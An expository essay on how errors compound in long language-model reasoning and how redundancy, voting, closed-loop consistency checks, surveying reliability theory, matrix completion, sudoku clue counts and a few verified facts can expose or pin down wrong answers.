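A language model that reasons step by step also builds a chain, since each step uses the results of earlier ones. It writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token is wrong with probability *e*, independently, and no error is ever repaired, the chance that *n* tokens are all correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.0045% for 10,000. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

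*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) objects that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If only 100 of the 1,000 tokens could go wrong, the chance of success would be 90% instead of 37%. It would still decay exponentially, though more slowly, if a text ten times as long had ten times as many tokens that could go wrong. The decay is slower than exponential only if the number of these tokens grows more slowly than the text or stops growing, and the paper argues this can happen for some tasks.

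Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, accept the formula as a first approximation but draw the opposite lesson from it. If a model gets each step right with probability *a*, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of *s* is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln a}$$

At a success rate of 50%, raising *a* from 99% to 99.9% extends this *horizon* from 69 steps to 693, so small gains on short tests can mean large gains on long tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that the length of task advanced agents can complete has doubled about every seven months, and recently about every four. It also warns that a longer horizon does not by itself make an agent reliable. By the formula, a model with a 50% chance of completing 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of completing only about 14.

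To test the assumption of constant accuracy, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that required no planning or memorization. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many five-letter words. In each turn, the model looked up the number for a given word and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of its runs without a mistake by turn 15. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model started out more accurate than that, so its accuracy must have fallen.

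Accuracy might fall partly because the text gets longer and partly because the model sees its own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones with a chosen share of errors. They scored each turn only on whether the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, so an inherited error didn't count against it. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*, and making the models larger did not remove it.

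*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) had earlier found a similar dependence. Models were more accurate and more confident about the last digit of an answer when the digits before it were correct, although the last digit can be calculated without them.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula for such an effect. If every step has the same error rate *q* when all earlier steps are correct, and earlier errors raise later error rates in proportion to a coefficient *c*, the error rate at step *t* is about *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t*−1). With *q* at 1% and *c* at 0.05, step 50 fails 11% of the time, and a run of 50 steps contains about 2.1 errors on average, compared with 0.5 if earlier errors had no effect. These values are illustrative, since the paper did not fit the formula to data.

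Self-conditioning makes further errors more likely after the first mistake. It does not change the chance of a flawless run, because every step in such a run follows a flawless history. It therefore matters little for a proof that one wrong step ruins, but a great deal for a long list of answers that should be mostly right.

By contrast, the Qwen3 *thinking models*, which write out their reasoning before each answer, were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. When Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could chain in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 9,750 steps. But thinking only removes the tendency to make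 new mistakes after old ones, so a total that is wrong at turn 10 is still wrong at turn 100 unless something corrects it.

Errors also tend to cluster in longer, more realistic tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such tasks, cites evidence that coding agents show measurable warning signs before they fail, and that failures concentrate at a particular stage of the work. For the same average error rate, clustering means that more runs finish without errors than the formula for independent errors predicts, but the runs that fail contain more errors.

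Fresh observations can stop the decline. In *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026), a test of long household tasks, plain vision-language models got worse as their errors accumulated, but an agent that checked the results of its actions and changed its plan did not. Each look at the room works like a new verified fact, because the agent can see where things are without relying on its earlier steps. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a decline in quality over long outputs, but its theory assumes that later tokens never undo an error, so it doesn't cover an agent that can look again.

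### Voting on every step

When no new observation is available, a model can repeat each step and choose an answer by vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position.

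The system kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is wrong with probability *e*, and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the winner is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^k}$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives:

| Required lead, *k* | Errors after voting | Chance of a flawless solution |
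|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 998,000 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors 999 times rarer, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, solved the puzzle without error.

Voting on complete solutions works much less well than voting on each step. Sinha and colleagues found that it only marginally lengthened the task their models could execute. If each of 500 steps is 99% reliable, fewer than 1% of complete runs are flawless, so the right answer may not appear among the votes. Voting on each step catches the error before the next step uses it. In the electrical analogy, this is equivalent to placing several resistors in parallel at each step.

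The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The model had the right strategy, a few lines of text described the whole position, and the researchers could compute the right move in advance to measure the error rate. But the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. This happened considerably more often when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and less often when it discarded such answers. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

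Voting can also make a step less accurate. If the model is wrong 60% of the time on some step, always in the same way, a single answer has a 40% chance of being right, but the winner of a vote that requires a lead of three has only a 23% chance. Requiring a larger lead reduces that chance further. Divided votes give some warning of such a step, because the winner takes longer to reach the required lead. But if the model makes the same mistake almost every time, the vote ends as quickly as it does on an easy step.

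## Can a closed loop of relations reveal an error?

A closed loop of relations can reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, because it compares answers to different questions that have to fit together. A vote can't, because it only compares repeated answers to one question. Suppose the historian has three reports, one for each pair among the bridge, the mill and the inn, on whether the two opened on the same side of 1900. If the bridge and the mill did, and the mill and the inn did, then the bridge and the inn must have too. In general, a loop must contain an even number of "differ" relations, because each one switches between "before 1900" and "1900 or later", and the last step has to return to the starting answer.

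If each relation is independently wrong 5% of the time, there are four possibilities:

| Wrong relations | Chance | Does the triangle close? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.74% | Yes |
| One | 13.54% | No |
| Two | 0.71% | Yes |
| Three | 0.01% | No |

Before the check, the chance of at least one error is 14.3%. If the triangle closes, it contains either no errors or two errors that cancel, as errors can in a chain. The chance of error then falls to 0.71/86.45, or 0.8%.

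Short loops make better checks. A loop of 20 such relations has a 64% chance of containing an error, and if the loop closes, the chance is still 36%. Relations between numbers are easier to check than yes-or-no relations, because two numerical errors cancel only if they are equal and opposite.

All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the bridge–mill and mill–inn relations come from one guidebook that gets both right or both wrong. If both are wrong, the errors always cancel, so closing the triangle tests only the third relation. The check leaves the chance that the guidebook is wrong at 5%.

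### Finding the bad relation

When a single triangle fails to close, its three relations are equally suspect. Overlapping triangles can narrow the search. If the historian adds the toll house and compares every pair of buildings, she has six relations and four triangles, with each relation in two triangles. If only the bridge–mill relation is wrong, the two triangles that contain it fail and the other two close. Bridge–mill is the only relation in both failed triangles. She still can't be certain that it is wrong, because the same triangles would fail if the bridge's relations to the inn and the toll house were both wrong. But if each relation independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, this pattern of failures means there is a 90% chance that bridge–mill is the only error.

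In a large network, many faults overlap and a computer has to sort them out. Lerman and Shi (2019), in *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing*, give a method for *group synchronization*, the task of recovering unknown values from comparisons between pairs. The values may be yes-or-no answers, or the directions in which cameras pointed when they took a set of photographs. The method works as follows:

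1. For each triangle, compute its inconsistency *d*, scaled so that 0 means it closes and 1 is the largest possible failure.
2. For each relation, average *d* over the triangles that contain it. This is the first estimate, *s*, of how wrong the relation is.
3. For each relation, weight its triangles by how sound their other two relations look. If those have estimates *s*₁ and *s*₂, the weight is proportional to $e^{-\beta(s_1+s_2)}$.
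4. Replace *s* with the weighted average of *d*.
5. Increase β and repeat steps 3 and 4.

If two relations in a triangle are right, the triangle's inconsistency equals the error in the third. Step 3 therefore favors the triangles most likely to measure a relation's error correctly. β starts low because the first estimates are crude, and it rises as they improve.

With the four buildings and a wrong bridge–mill relation, using β = 2 and then β = 4 gives these estimates:

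| Relation | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge–mill | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bridge or mill to inn or toll house | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Inn–toll house | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The historian can then discard the bridge–mill relation and work from the others. In larger networks, Lerman and Shi suggest using the estimates as weights in a least-squares fit.

They prove that the estimates converge to the true errors if, for every relation, fewer than one in five of its triangles contain another faulty relation. This holds even if an adversary chooses the faults within that limit. The four buildings are too few to meet this condition, since half of the bridge–inn relation's triangles contain the fault, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the success above. If the faults are random, the method tolerates any fixed rate of random replacement below 100%, provided the network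 is large enough.

### Errors that no loop can reveal

Some errors leave every loop closed, however many loops there are. Let the true value of claim *i* be *x*ᵢ, and let the relation from *i* to *j* report the difference *x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ plus an error *e*ᵢⱼ. Suppose each claim also has a number *b*, and every error has the form

$$e_{ij} = b_j - b_i$$

Around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the errors add up to

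$$(b_B - b_A) + (b_C - b_B) + (b_A - b_C) = 0$$

The true differences also add up to zero, so the loop closes. The same cancellation happens in a loop of any length, because each *b* appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

These are also the only errors that leave every loop closed. If every loop closes, we can give any one claim its true value and compute the others by following relations. Two routes to the same claim must give the same value, because otherwise they would form a loop that doesn't close. The relations are therefore exactly what we would observe if the computed values were true, and *b* is the difference between each computed value and the true one. Lerman and Shi state the general result that consistent relations correspond to one set of values, up to a common shift.

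For yes-or-no claims, the equivalent of *b* is a choice of which claims to reverse. Two wrong relations in a triangle always share one claim, and reversing that claim changes the relations in the same way as the two errors. The 0.8% of errors that the triangle check missed all came from such pairs.

A shared bias can easily produce errors that closed loops don't reveal. Suppose a county register dates stone buildings correctly and brick buildings ten years too late. If the historian takes all her relations from the register, every comparison between a stone and a brick building is wrong by ten years, yet every loop closes. Adding more buildings from the register would give her more closed loops but no sign of the bias. Verifying the dates of five stone buildings would not help either. But if she verifies the dates of one stone building and one brick building, the difference between them will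 contradict the register.

A closed loop reveals some shared biases but not others. If a surveyor's instrument adds 1 cm to each of the leveling loop's three legs, the misclosure grows by 3 cm. But if the marks on her staff are 1% too far apart, every height difference comes out about 1% too small, and the loop closes just as well as before. The staff's error is proportional to height, so it has the same effect as changing the claimed heights themselves.

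### How large an error can stay hidden?

An error that a loop could in principle reveal may still be too small to distinguish from measurement noise. The geodesist Willem Baarda worked out the limits of detection in 1967 and 1968. In *A half century of Baarda's concept of reliability*, Matsuoka, Klein and colleagues say his theory has been standard practice for quality control in surveying ever since.

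Each measurement has a *redundancy number*, *r*, the fraction of an error in that measurement that appears in its own residual. In the leveling loop with equal weights, *r* is 1/3 because each leg absorbs a third of the misclosure. If the measurements are uncorrelated, the redundancy numbers add up to the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns, so they show how the network's spare information is distributed among the measurements. A measurement that belongs to no loop has *r* = 0, so the residuals cannot reveal an error in it.

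Baarda's test divides each residual by its expected size, σ√*r*, where σ is the typical error of the measurement. A common choice is to flag a result beyond 3.29, which gives a false alarm for only one sound measurement in a thousand. To be flagged 80% of the time, an error must push the average result 0.84 past that cut-off, to 4.13. An error of size *E* raises the average by *E*√*r*/σ, so the *minimal detectable bias* is

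$$E_{\min} = \frac{4.13\,\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}$$

If an error of this size goes unnoticed, the residual absorbs a fraction *r* of it, and the rest, (1 − *r*)*E*, remains in the adjusted measurement. Baarda called a network's ability to expose errors its internal reliability, and its ability to limit the harm from undetected ones its external reliability. For measurements with a typical error of 1 cm, the two compare as follows:

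| Network | *r* | Smallest detectable error | Left in the result if missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | None is detectable | All of it |
| Triangle | 0.33 | 7.2 cm | 4.8 cm |
| Four points, every pair measured | 0.50 | 5.8 cm | 2.9 cm |
| Ten points, every pair measured | 0.80 | 4.6 cm | 0.9 cm |

Going from three points to ten lowers the smallest detectable error by only about a third, and no amount of redundancy lowers it below 4.13 cm. The same increase cuts the effect of a missed error by four-fifths, so extra relations are more useful for limiting the effect of a hidden error than for finding it.

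Detecting an error is also easier than identifying the faulty measurement. In the leveling loop, all three residuals are equal, so the test can't identify the bad leg even if the error is a meter. Surveyors with larger networks often remove the measurement with the most extreme result, adjust again and repeat. This is called *data snooping*. Baarda's formula considers one suspect measurement at a time and doesn't give the chance that this procedure will identify the faulty one. Matsuoka and colleagues note that fast personal computers have made simulation a practical alternative. A surveyor can generate thousands of artificial sets of measurements, plant errors in them and count how often the procedure finds them.

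### Which measurements need protection?

Someone who falsifies measurements can choose errors that leave no residual. Power-grid operators have to consider this because they estimate the state of a whole grid from scattered sensors. In the simplified DC model, the unknowns are the voltage phase angles at the substations, and the power flowing along a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its ends. Earlier research had shown that an attacker who knew the grid's layout could falsify readings in this model without detection. In *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, Bobba and colleagues (2010) proved that protecting a set of *basic measurements*, which contains just enough readings to compute every unknown, is necessary and sufficient to detect such attacks.

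The proof that no loop can detect a shift also shows why this number is needed. False readings go undetected only if they match some shift *b* of the angles. A protected reading on a line forces *b* to be the same at both ends. If protected lines connect every substation to the reference point, where *b* is zero, then *b* is zero everywhere, and the attacker can make no undetectable changes except those small enough to pass for noise. If some group of substations has no protected connection to the rest, the whole group can still shift together.

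A grid with 300 substations has 299 unknown angles, since one serves as the reference, so it needs 299 protected readings whether it has 400 sensors or 1,000. Extra unprotected sensors do help against accidental faults, and an independent measurement of an angle can replace one protected reading. The need for so many protected readings is discouraging for anyone who hopes to secure many claims against deliberate deception by protecting only a few facts. But the protected facts can be relations, which a supervisor may find much easier to verify than claims.

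### Consistency checks on models

The same reasoning can test models whose answers nobody can grade directly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* applied it in 2023 to chess, forecasting and law. The chess tests used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person and scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling can't change who should win, but the scores differed by more than 0.25 on 0.6% of 200,000 such boards. Playing the only legal move shouldn't change the score either, but the score changed by more than 0.25 in about 0.05% of 400,000 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after the move it had recommended. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the failure rate by a factor of only 3 to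 6.6.

The forecasting test asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about future events, using 380 questions in 1,220 variants. It counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Relation between the answers | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewordings get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
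| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes's rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple relations than on Bayes's rule, which connects four answers. Telling it to consider each question together with its opposite cut strong negation failures to 2.9%, but failures on rewordings rose to 17.3%, and the forecasts did not become more consistent overall.

In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, based on real criminal records and altered versions of them. In 78 cases, it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was made worse. It failed less often than in forecasting, which the paper attributes to the small number of facts in each case. With so few facts, a model could apply a simple rule consistently even if the rule were bad.

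In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues asked whether consistency predicts accuracy. They treated a model's probabilities as prices and measured the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For example, a forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite has overpriced the pair. The researchers tested eight models, some prompted in more than one way, on ten relations, and compared the results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome.

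On questions from prediction markets, violations of the rule for conditional probability had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so less consistent forecasters were usually less accurate. On questions made from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. Violations of the negation rule were much less reliable predictors of accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 respectively, probably because that rule is too easy to satisfy. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

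They also adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy a chosen relation. This made the forecasts more consistent on that relation, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other relations. Consistency can therefore help compare forecasters even if optimizing for it doesn't reliably improve them.

Newer models do better on the simplest checks. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%. In their own study, they tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. Each of 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, the models judged whether it applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did.

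The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what its random variation would explain. For Qwen, the difference was 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities from its first output token and 0.122 when it wrote them out. With the first-token method, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The measured inconsistency can therefore depend heavily on how a tester extracts the probabilities.

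Jev also made two errors that cancelled out in one check. It overestimated the probability of a single label by 0.047 on average and underestimated the probability of "one of the other two" by 0.043, so the two probabilities added up to almost exactly 1 on average. But its probabilities for the three single labels added up to 1.14, because that sum included the first error three times and the second not at all. Li and colleagues could find this bias without knowing any correct labels. When they asked Jev to choose among the three labels in one question, its probabilities always added up to 1, so that format could not have revealed the bias.

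## How many verified facts leave only one answer?

Checking relations around a closed loop can expose a faulty one, but even correct relations may allow more than one consistent assignment. The verified facts must break every symmetry to leave only one, so their placement matters as much as their number. For example, a surveyor correcting a datum defect must fix the map's position, direction and size, and a grid operator's protected readings must reach every substation.

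With "agree" and "differ" relations, an anchor settles only the claims that a path of relations connects to it. If there are *c* separate groups of connected claims, there are 2^*c* consistent assignments, and the supervisor needs *c* anchors, one in each group.

Suppose 100 claims form ten groups of ten. Ten anchors settle every claim if each group gets one, but 90 anchors can leave ten claims open if they all miss the same group. A supervisor who checks ten claims at random will reach between six and seven groups on average, so about a third of the answers will still depend on a guess.

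### Filling in a table

Numbers in a table can also determine one another. Suppose 1,000 people each have an opinion of 1,000 films, which makes a table of a million ratings. If five traits of the films, and each person's taste for those traits, explain every rating, the table has a *rank* of 5. Five of its columns then determine the rest, because every other column is a weighted sum of those five. The five columns contain 5,000 numbers, and each of the remaining 995 columns needs only five weights, which adds 4,975. In general, a square table with side *n* and rank *r* has this many free numbers:

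$$r(2n - r)$$

For the films this is 9,975, or about 1% of the entries. Recovering the other 99% is called *matrix completion*. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) and *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (Candès and Tao, 2009) show when a computer can do this from randomly placed entries. Searching directly for the table of lowest rank takes too long, so the method in both papers minimizes a convex substitute, the sum of the table's singular values. These values measure how strongly each underlying trait contributes.

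Every row and column needs enough known entries. Once the films' traits are known, each person has five unknown tastes, and each rating supplies one equation. If a person has rated only four films, different sets of tastes could fit those ratings but predict different opinions of other films. The same is true of a film with only four ratings. Exactly five ratings per person would not be enough either. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, point out that if no row has more than *r* known entries, some table of rank *r* fits them, whatever their values.

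Random placement therefore requires more entries than there are free numbers. If 9,975 ratings fall at random, each person has about ten on average, but about 29 people and 29 films have fewer than five. With 20,000 ratings, there is about a 97% chance that every person and film has at least five, which is necessary for recovery but doesn't guarantee it. With *m* random entries, roughly *n* times e^(−*m*/*n*) rows are empty, and this number drops below one only when *m* exceeds *n* log *n*. This is why random placement requires an extra logarithmic factor. Candès and Tao's guarantee requires on the order of *nr* times a power of log *n* entries.

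Even a well-spread sample fails if the information in the table is concentrated in one place. A table with a single nonzero entry has a rank of 1, but 20,000 random entries out of a million will miss that entry 98% of the time, and a table of zeros will then fit perfectly. To exclude such cases, the guarantees require *incoherence*, which has nothing to do with coherence among beliefs. The usual measure for the columns is

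$$\mu = \frac{n}{r}\,\max_i \lVert P e_i \rVert^2$$

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of *n* numbers with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere, and *P* projects it onto the space of all weighted sums of the table's columns. The value is 1 when every row has an equal share in that space, and it rises to *n*/*r* when one row has a whole dimension to itself. It is 1,000 for the table with one nonzero entry. The other entries in that table reveal nothing about the nonzero one, and any fact like that has to be checked directly. The guarantees require low values for both rows and columns, and a related condition on how the two combine.

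### Seventeen clues

In a sudoku, each row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. These rules are hard constraints, and the printed clues are the anchors. A proper puzzle has only one solution. *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (McGuire, Tugemann and Civario, 2012) proves that no puzzle with 16 clues is proper. Collectors have found 49,151 proper puzzles with 17 clues.

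A puzzle can have many more clues and still have more than one solution. One that shows every 1, every 2, and so on up to every 7 has 63 clues, but swapping all the 8s and 9s in one solution gives another. Seven clues are never enough, because they leave out at least two digits, which can be swapped in the same way.

Some symmetries affect only a small part of the grid. McGuire and colleagues show a completed grid whose first row has a 9 in column 1 and a 5 in column 5, while its second row has a 5 in column 1 and a 9 in column 5. Swapping the 5s and 9s in those four cells leaves the same digits in each row, column and box. If a setter erases the four cells and prints the other 77, the puzzle has two solutions.

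The four cells form an *unavoidable set*, meaning that every proper puzzle with this solution needs a clue in at least one of them. If every unavoidable set contains a clue, the solution is unique, because the cells where a second solution differed from the first would form an unavoidable set with no clue in it. Similarly, for any set of claims, anchors leave only the true assignment if every other consistent assignment gets at least one anchored claim wrong.

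There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed sudoku grids. Changes such as relabeling digits or rotating the grid don't affect how many clues a solution needs, so McGuire and colleagues had to examine only 5,472,730,538 essentially different grids. But each grid has 3.4 × 10¹⁶ possible choices of 16 cells. To avoid trying them all, their program listed the unavoidable sets of up to 12 cells, about 360 in a typical grid, and looked for choices of 16 cells that included at least one cell from every set. A sudoku solver then tested whether any of these choices gave a unique solution.

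Finding such cells is a case of the *hitting set problem*, which is NP-complete. The program saved most of its time by looking for unavoidable sets with no cells in common. If it had chosen 15 clues and two such sets still contained none of them, a sixteenth clue could not be in both, so the program could abandon that choice. The final version took an average of 3.6 seconds per grid. The whole search used 7.1 million processor-core hours during 2011, or about 800 processor-years. The 2006 version would have needed an estimated 300,000 processor-years.

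A proof by exhaustive search is only as reliable as the program. McGuire and colleagues had no 16-clue puzzle to test theirs on, so they made a version that searched for 17-clue puzzles and ran it on every grid known to have one. It found all the known puzzles.

Seventeen clues are enough for only a small share of Sudoku grids. The known 17-clue puzzles have 46,294 essentially different solutions, about one in 118,000 of all essentially different grids. In *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues*, Eppstein and Zhang (2026) construct about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ grids that need at least 18. Each grid splits into nine non-overlapping groups of nine cells, and each group forms a 3 × 3 square in which the same three digits appear once in every row and column. If a group has only one clue, swapping its other two digits gives another valid solution, so each group needs at least two clues and the whole grid needs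 at least 18.

For much larger sudokus, nearly every cell may need a clue. Eppstein and Zhang prove that for most completed grids of side *n*², the share of cells that a setter can leave blank is at most of order 1/log *n*. They use the fact that each set of clues can determine at most one grid, and there are far more grids than small sets of clues.

A setter also has an advantage over a supervisor because he knows the solution and can choose the cells that suit it. Suppose a solver starts with an empty grid and may ask for the digit in any cell. Seventeen answers have at most 9¹⁷, or 1.7 × 10¹⁶, possible combinations, too few to distinguish the 6.7 × 10²¹ possible grids. Twenty-two answers also have too few, so to be sure of identifying any grid she must ask about at least 23 cells, however cleverly she chooses each one.

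### How hard is it to find the fewest facts?

*The Fewest Clues Problem* (Demaine, Ma and colleagues, 2016) studies how hard it is to find the smallest number of added clues that gives a puzzle exactly one solution. Even testing a proposed set of clues is hard. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of research on games and puzzles, reports that deciding whether a sudoku has a second solution is NP-complete, even when the first is known.

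Finding the fewest clues combines this test with a search over possible clues. Demaine and colleagues prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for sudoku on grids of any size. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are the hardest that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and checking it, if it could get instant answers to any NP question. Computer scientists generally believe these are harder than NP-complete problems.

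The difficulty appears even when each relation offers only two alternatives, such as "not A, or B". A computer can quickly find an assignment consistent with such relations, but Demaine and colleagues show that finding the fewest clues for them is still NP-complete. The historian's rules about the mayor, the Sunday opening and the tolls have this form. She can therefore work out what follows from each archive visit, but if she had thousands of such rules, no known fast method would always find the shortest list of visits.

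In *Meta Theorem for Hardness on FCP-Problem*, Nagao and Sekiguchi (2025) describe a conjecture that every NP-complete problem has a Σ₂ᵖ-complete fewest-clues version. They prove this for problems that meet certain conditions, including four pencil puzzles, but the general conjecture remains open. Eppstein and Zhang also leave open how hard it is to find the fewest clues for a given completed sudoku.

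All these results concern the worst case and the exact minimum number of checks. A supervisor can usually make a few more checks than the minimum, as long as the checks break the symmetries that would otherwise leave more than one answer.

### Choosing from a short list

Sudoku's rules are certain, but a supervisor may have to infer the relations she uses from data that are mostly false. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers data in which only a fraction α of the points are genuine and an adversary may have invented the rest. If α is one half, the adversary can copy the pattern of the genuine points and shift it to another place. The data then support two answers equally well, so no analysis of them can reveal which is right.

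An algorithm can still return both. In *list-decodable learning*, it returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. False points that resemble the genuine ones move the answer only slightly, while very different ones form a separate cluster. To create a convincing rival cluster, the adversary needs about as many points as the genuine cluster has, which keeps the list short. If 10% of the points are genuine, there is room for roughly ten clusters.

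Charikar and colleagues then add a few verified points, which they call *semi-verified learning*. They expect to need on the order of log *m* verified points to choose among *m* answers. If each wrong answer has at most a 50% chance of fitting each verified point, the expected number of wrong answers left after *k* points is at most (*m* − 1)/2^*k*. Eight points reduce this bound to 0.035 for ten answers, and 15 points reduce it to 0.03 for 1,000 answers, so a list a hundred times as long needs only seven more points. However, distinguishing two answers that make nearly the same predictions takes many more points.

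In the early methods, the best answer on the list could still be quite inaccurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, examine the task of finding the center of a bell-shaped cloud of genuine points in *d* dimensions. They show that a longer list can contain an answer within any chosen distance ε of the true center, measured in standard deviations. The required length is

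$$L = \exp\left(O\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

The *O* hides a constant factor. No method can work with a much shorter list, and its length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. About (log *L*)/ε² verified points are then enough to choose a sufficiently accurate answer from the list.

Suppose the hidden constants are 1, 10% of the points are genuine, there are 1,000 dimensions and the allowed error is half a standard deviation. The list then has about 1.6 billion answers, but about 85 verified points are enough to choose from it. Estimating the center this accurately from verified points alone would take about *d*/ε², or 4,000, of them. But under the same assumption about constants, the algorithm needs more than 10⁶³ untrusted points, so the result is evidence of what the data could determine, but not yet a practical method.

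Meister and Valiant prove a similar result for yes-or-no claims. Suppose each of many reviewers judges two randomly chosen claims, and 30% of the reviewers are always right, while the other 70% may lie in any way they like. Each pair of claims has four possible sets of answers. At least about 30% of the reviewers who judged the pair give the correct set, and at least one of the four sets must come from 25% or fewer. The supervisor can therefore safely rule out any set that 25% or fewer gave, which gives her a sound relation between every two claims.

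If each reviewer judges *r* claims, this works when the share of reliable reviewers is above 1/2^*r*. If each reviewer judges ten claims, one reliable reviewer in 1,000 is enough. At exactly 1/2^*r*, the liars can make every set of answers equally common, so the reviews contain no information.

These relations still allow several assignments, but a fixed number of randomly chosen verified answers is enough to get most claims right, however many claims there are, because relations among all the pairs leave only a limited variety of consistent assignments. A theorem that Meister and Valiant cite implies that a list of about 24,000 assignments can include one within 10% of any consistent assignment, whether there are a thousand claims or a billion. But the number of reviewers has to grow roughly as *n*^*r*. With 1,000 claims (*n*) and ten per reviewer (*r*), that is about 10³⁰ reviewers.

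Getting every answer right can take far more checks than getting most of them right. In an example from Meister and Valiant, the relations only forbid certain sets of claims from all being false. With 1,000 claims, no two of which can both be false, a supervisor who answers "true" to everything makes at most one mistake without checking anything. If one claim is false and she has no information about which one, she must check 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

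### Chosen and random checks

Suppose the relations leave 1,000 candidate world-views, each a complete set of answers, and one of them is true. If every yes-or-no question divides the remaining candidates in half, ten questions are enough to find the true one, because ten questions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers.

A supervisor who can't choose her questions this well can check claims at random and discard every candidate that gets one wrong. A candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of all claims survives *k* checks with a probability below (1 − ε)^*k*, which is less than e^(−ε*k*). With *m* candidates, the chance that any such bad one survives is at most *m* times this figure. To keep that chance below δ, she needs

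$$k \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{m}{\delta}$$

For 1,000 candidates, an error of at most 5% and 95% confidence, this gives 199 checks. Calculating directly with 0.95^*k* lowers the number only to 194.

| Candidates | Allowed error | Ideal chosen questions | Random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 10 | 199 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 20 | 337 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 991 |

Ideal questions find the exact answer with far fewer checks, but they may not exist. If each candidate says that a different claim is the only false one, a question about any claim usually eliminates only one candidate, and the search can take 999 questions. Finding the exact answer would also add little, since any two of these candidates agree on 99.8% of the claims. Even when good questions exist, the supervisor has to know what the candidates are and where they disagree to choose them. For random checks, she only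 needs an upper limit on the number of candidates.

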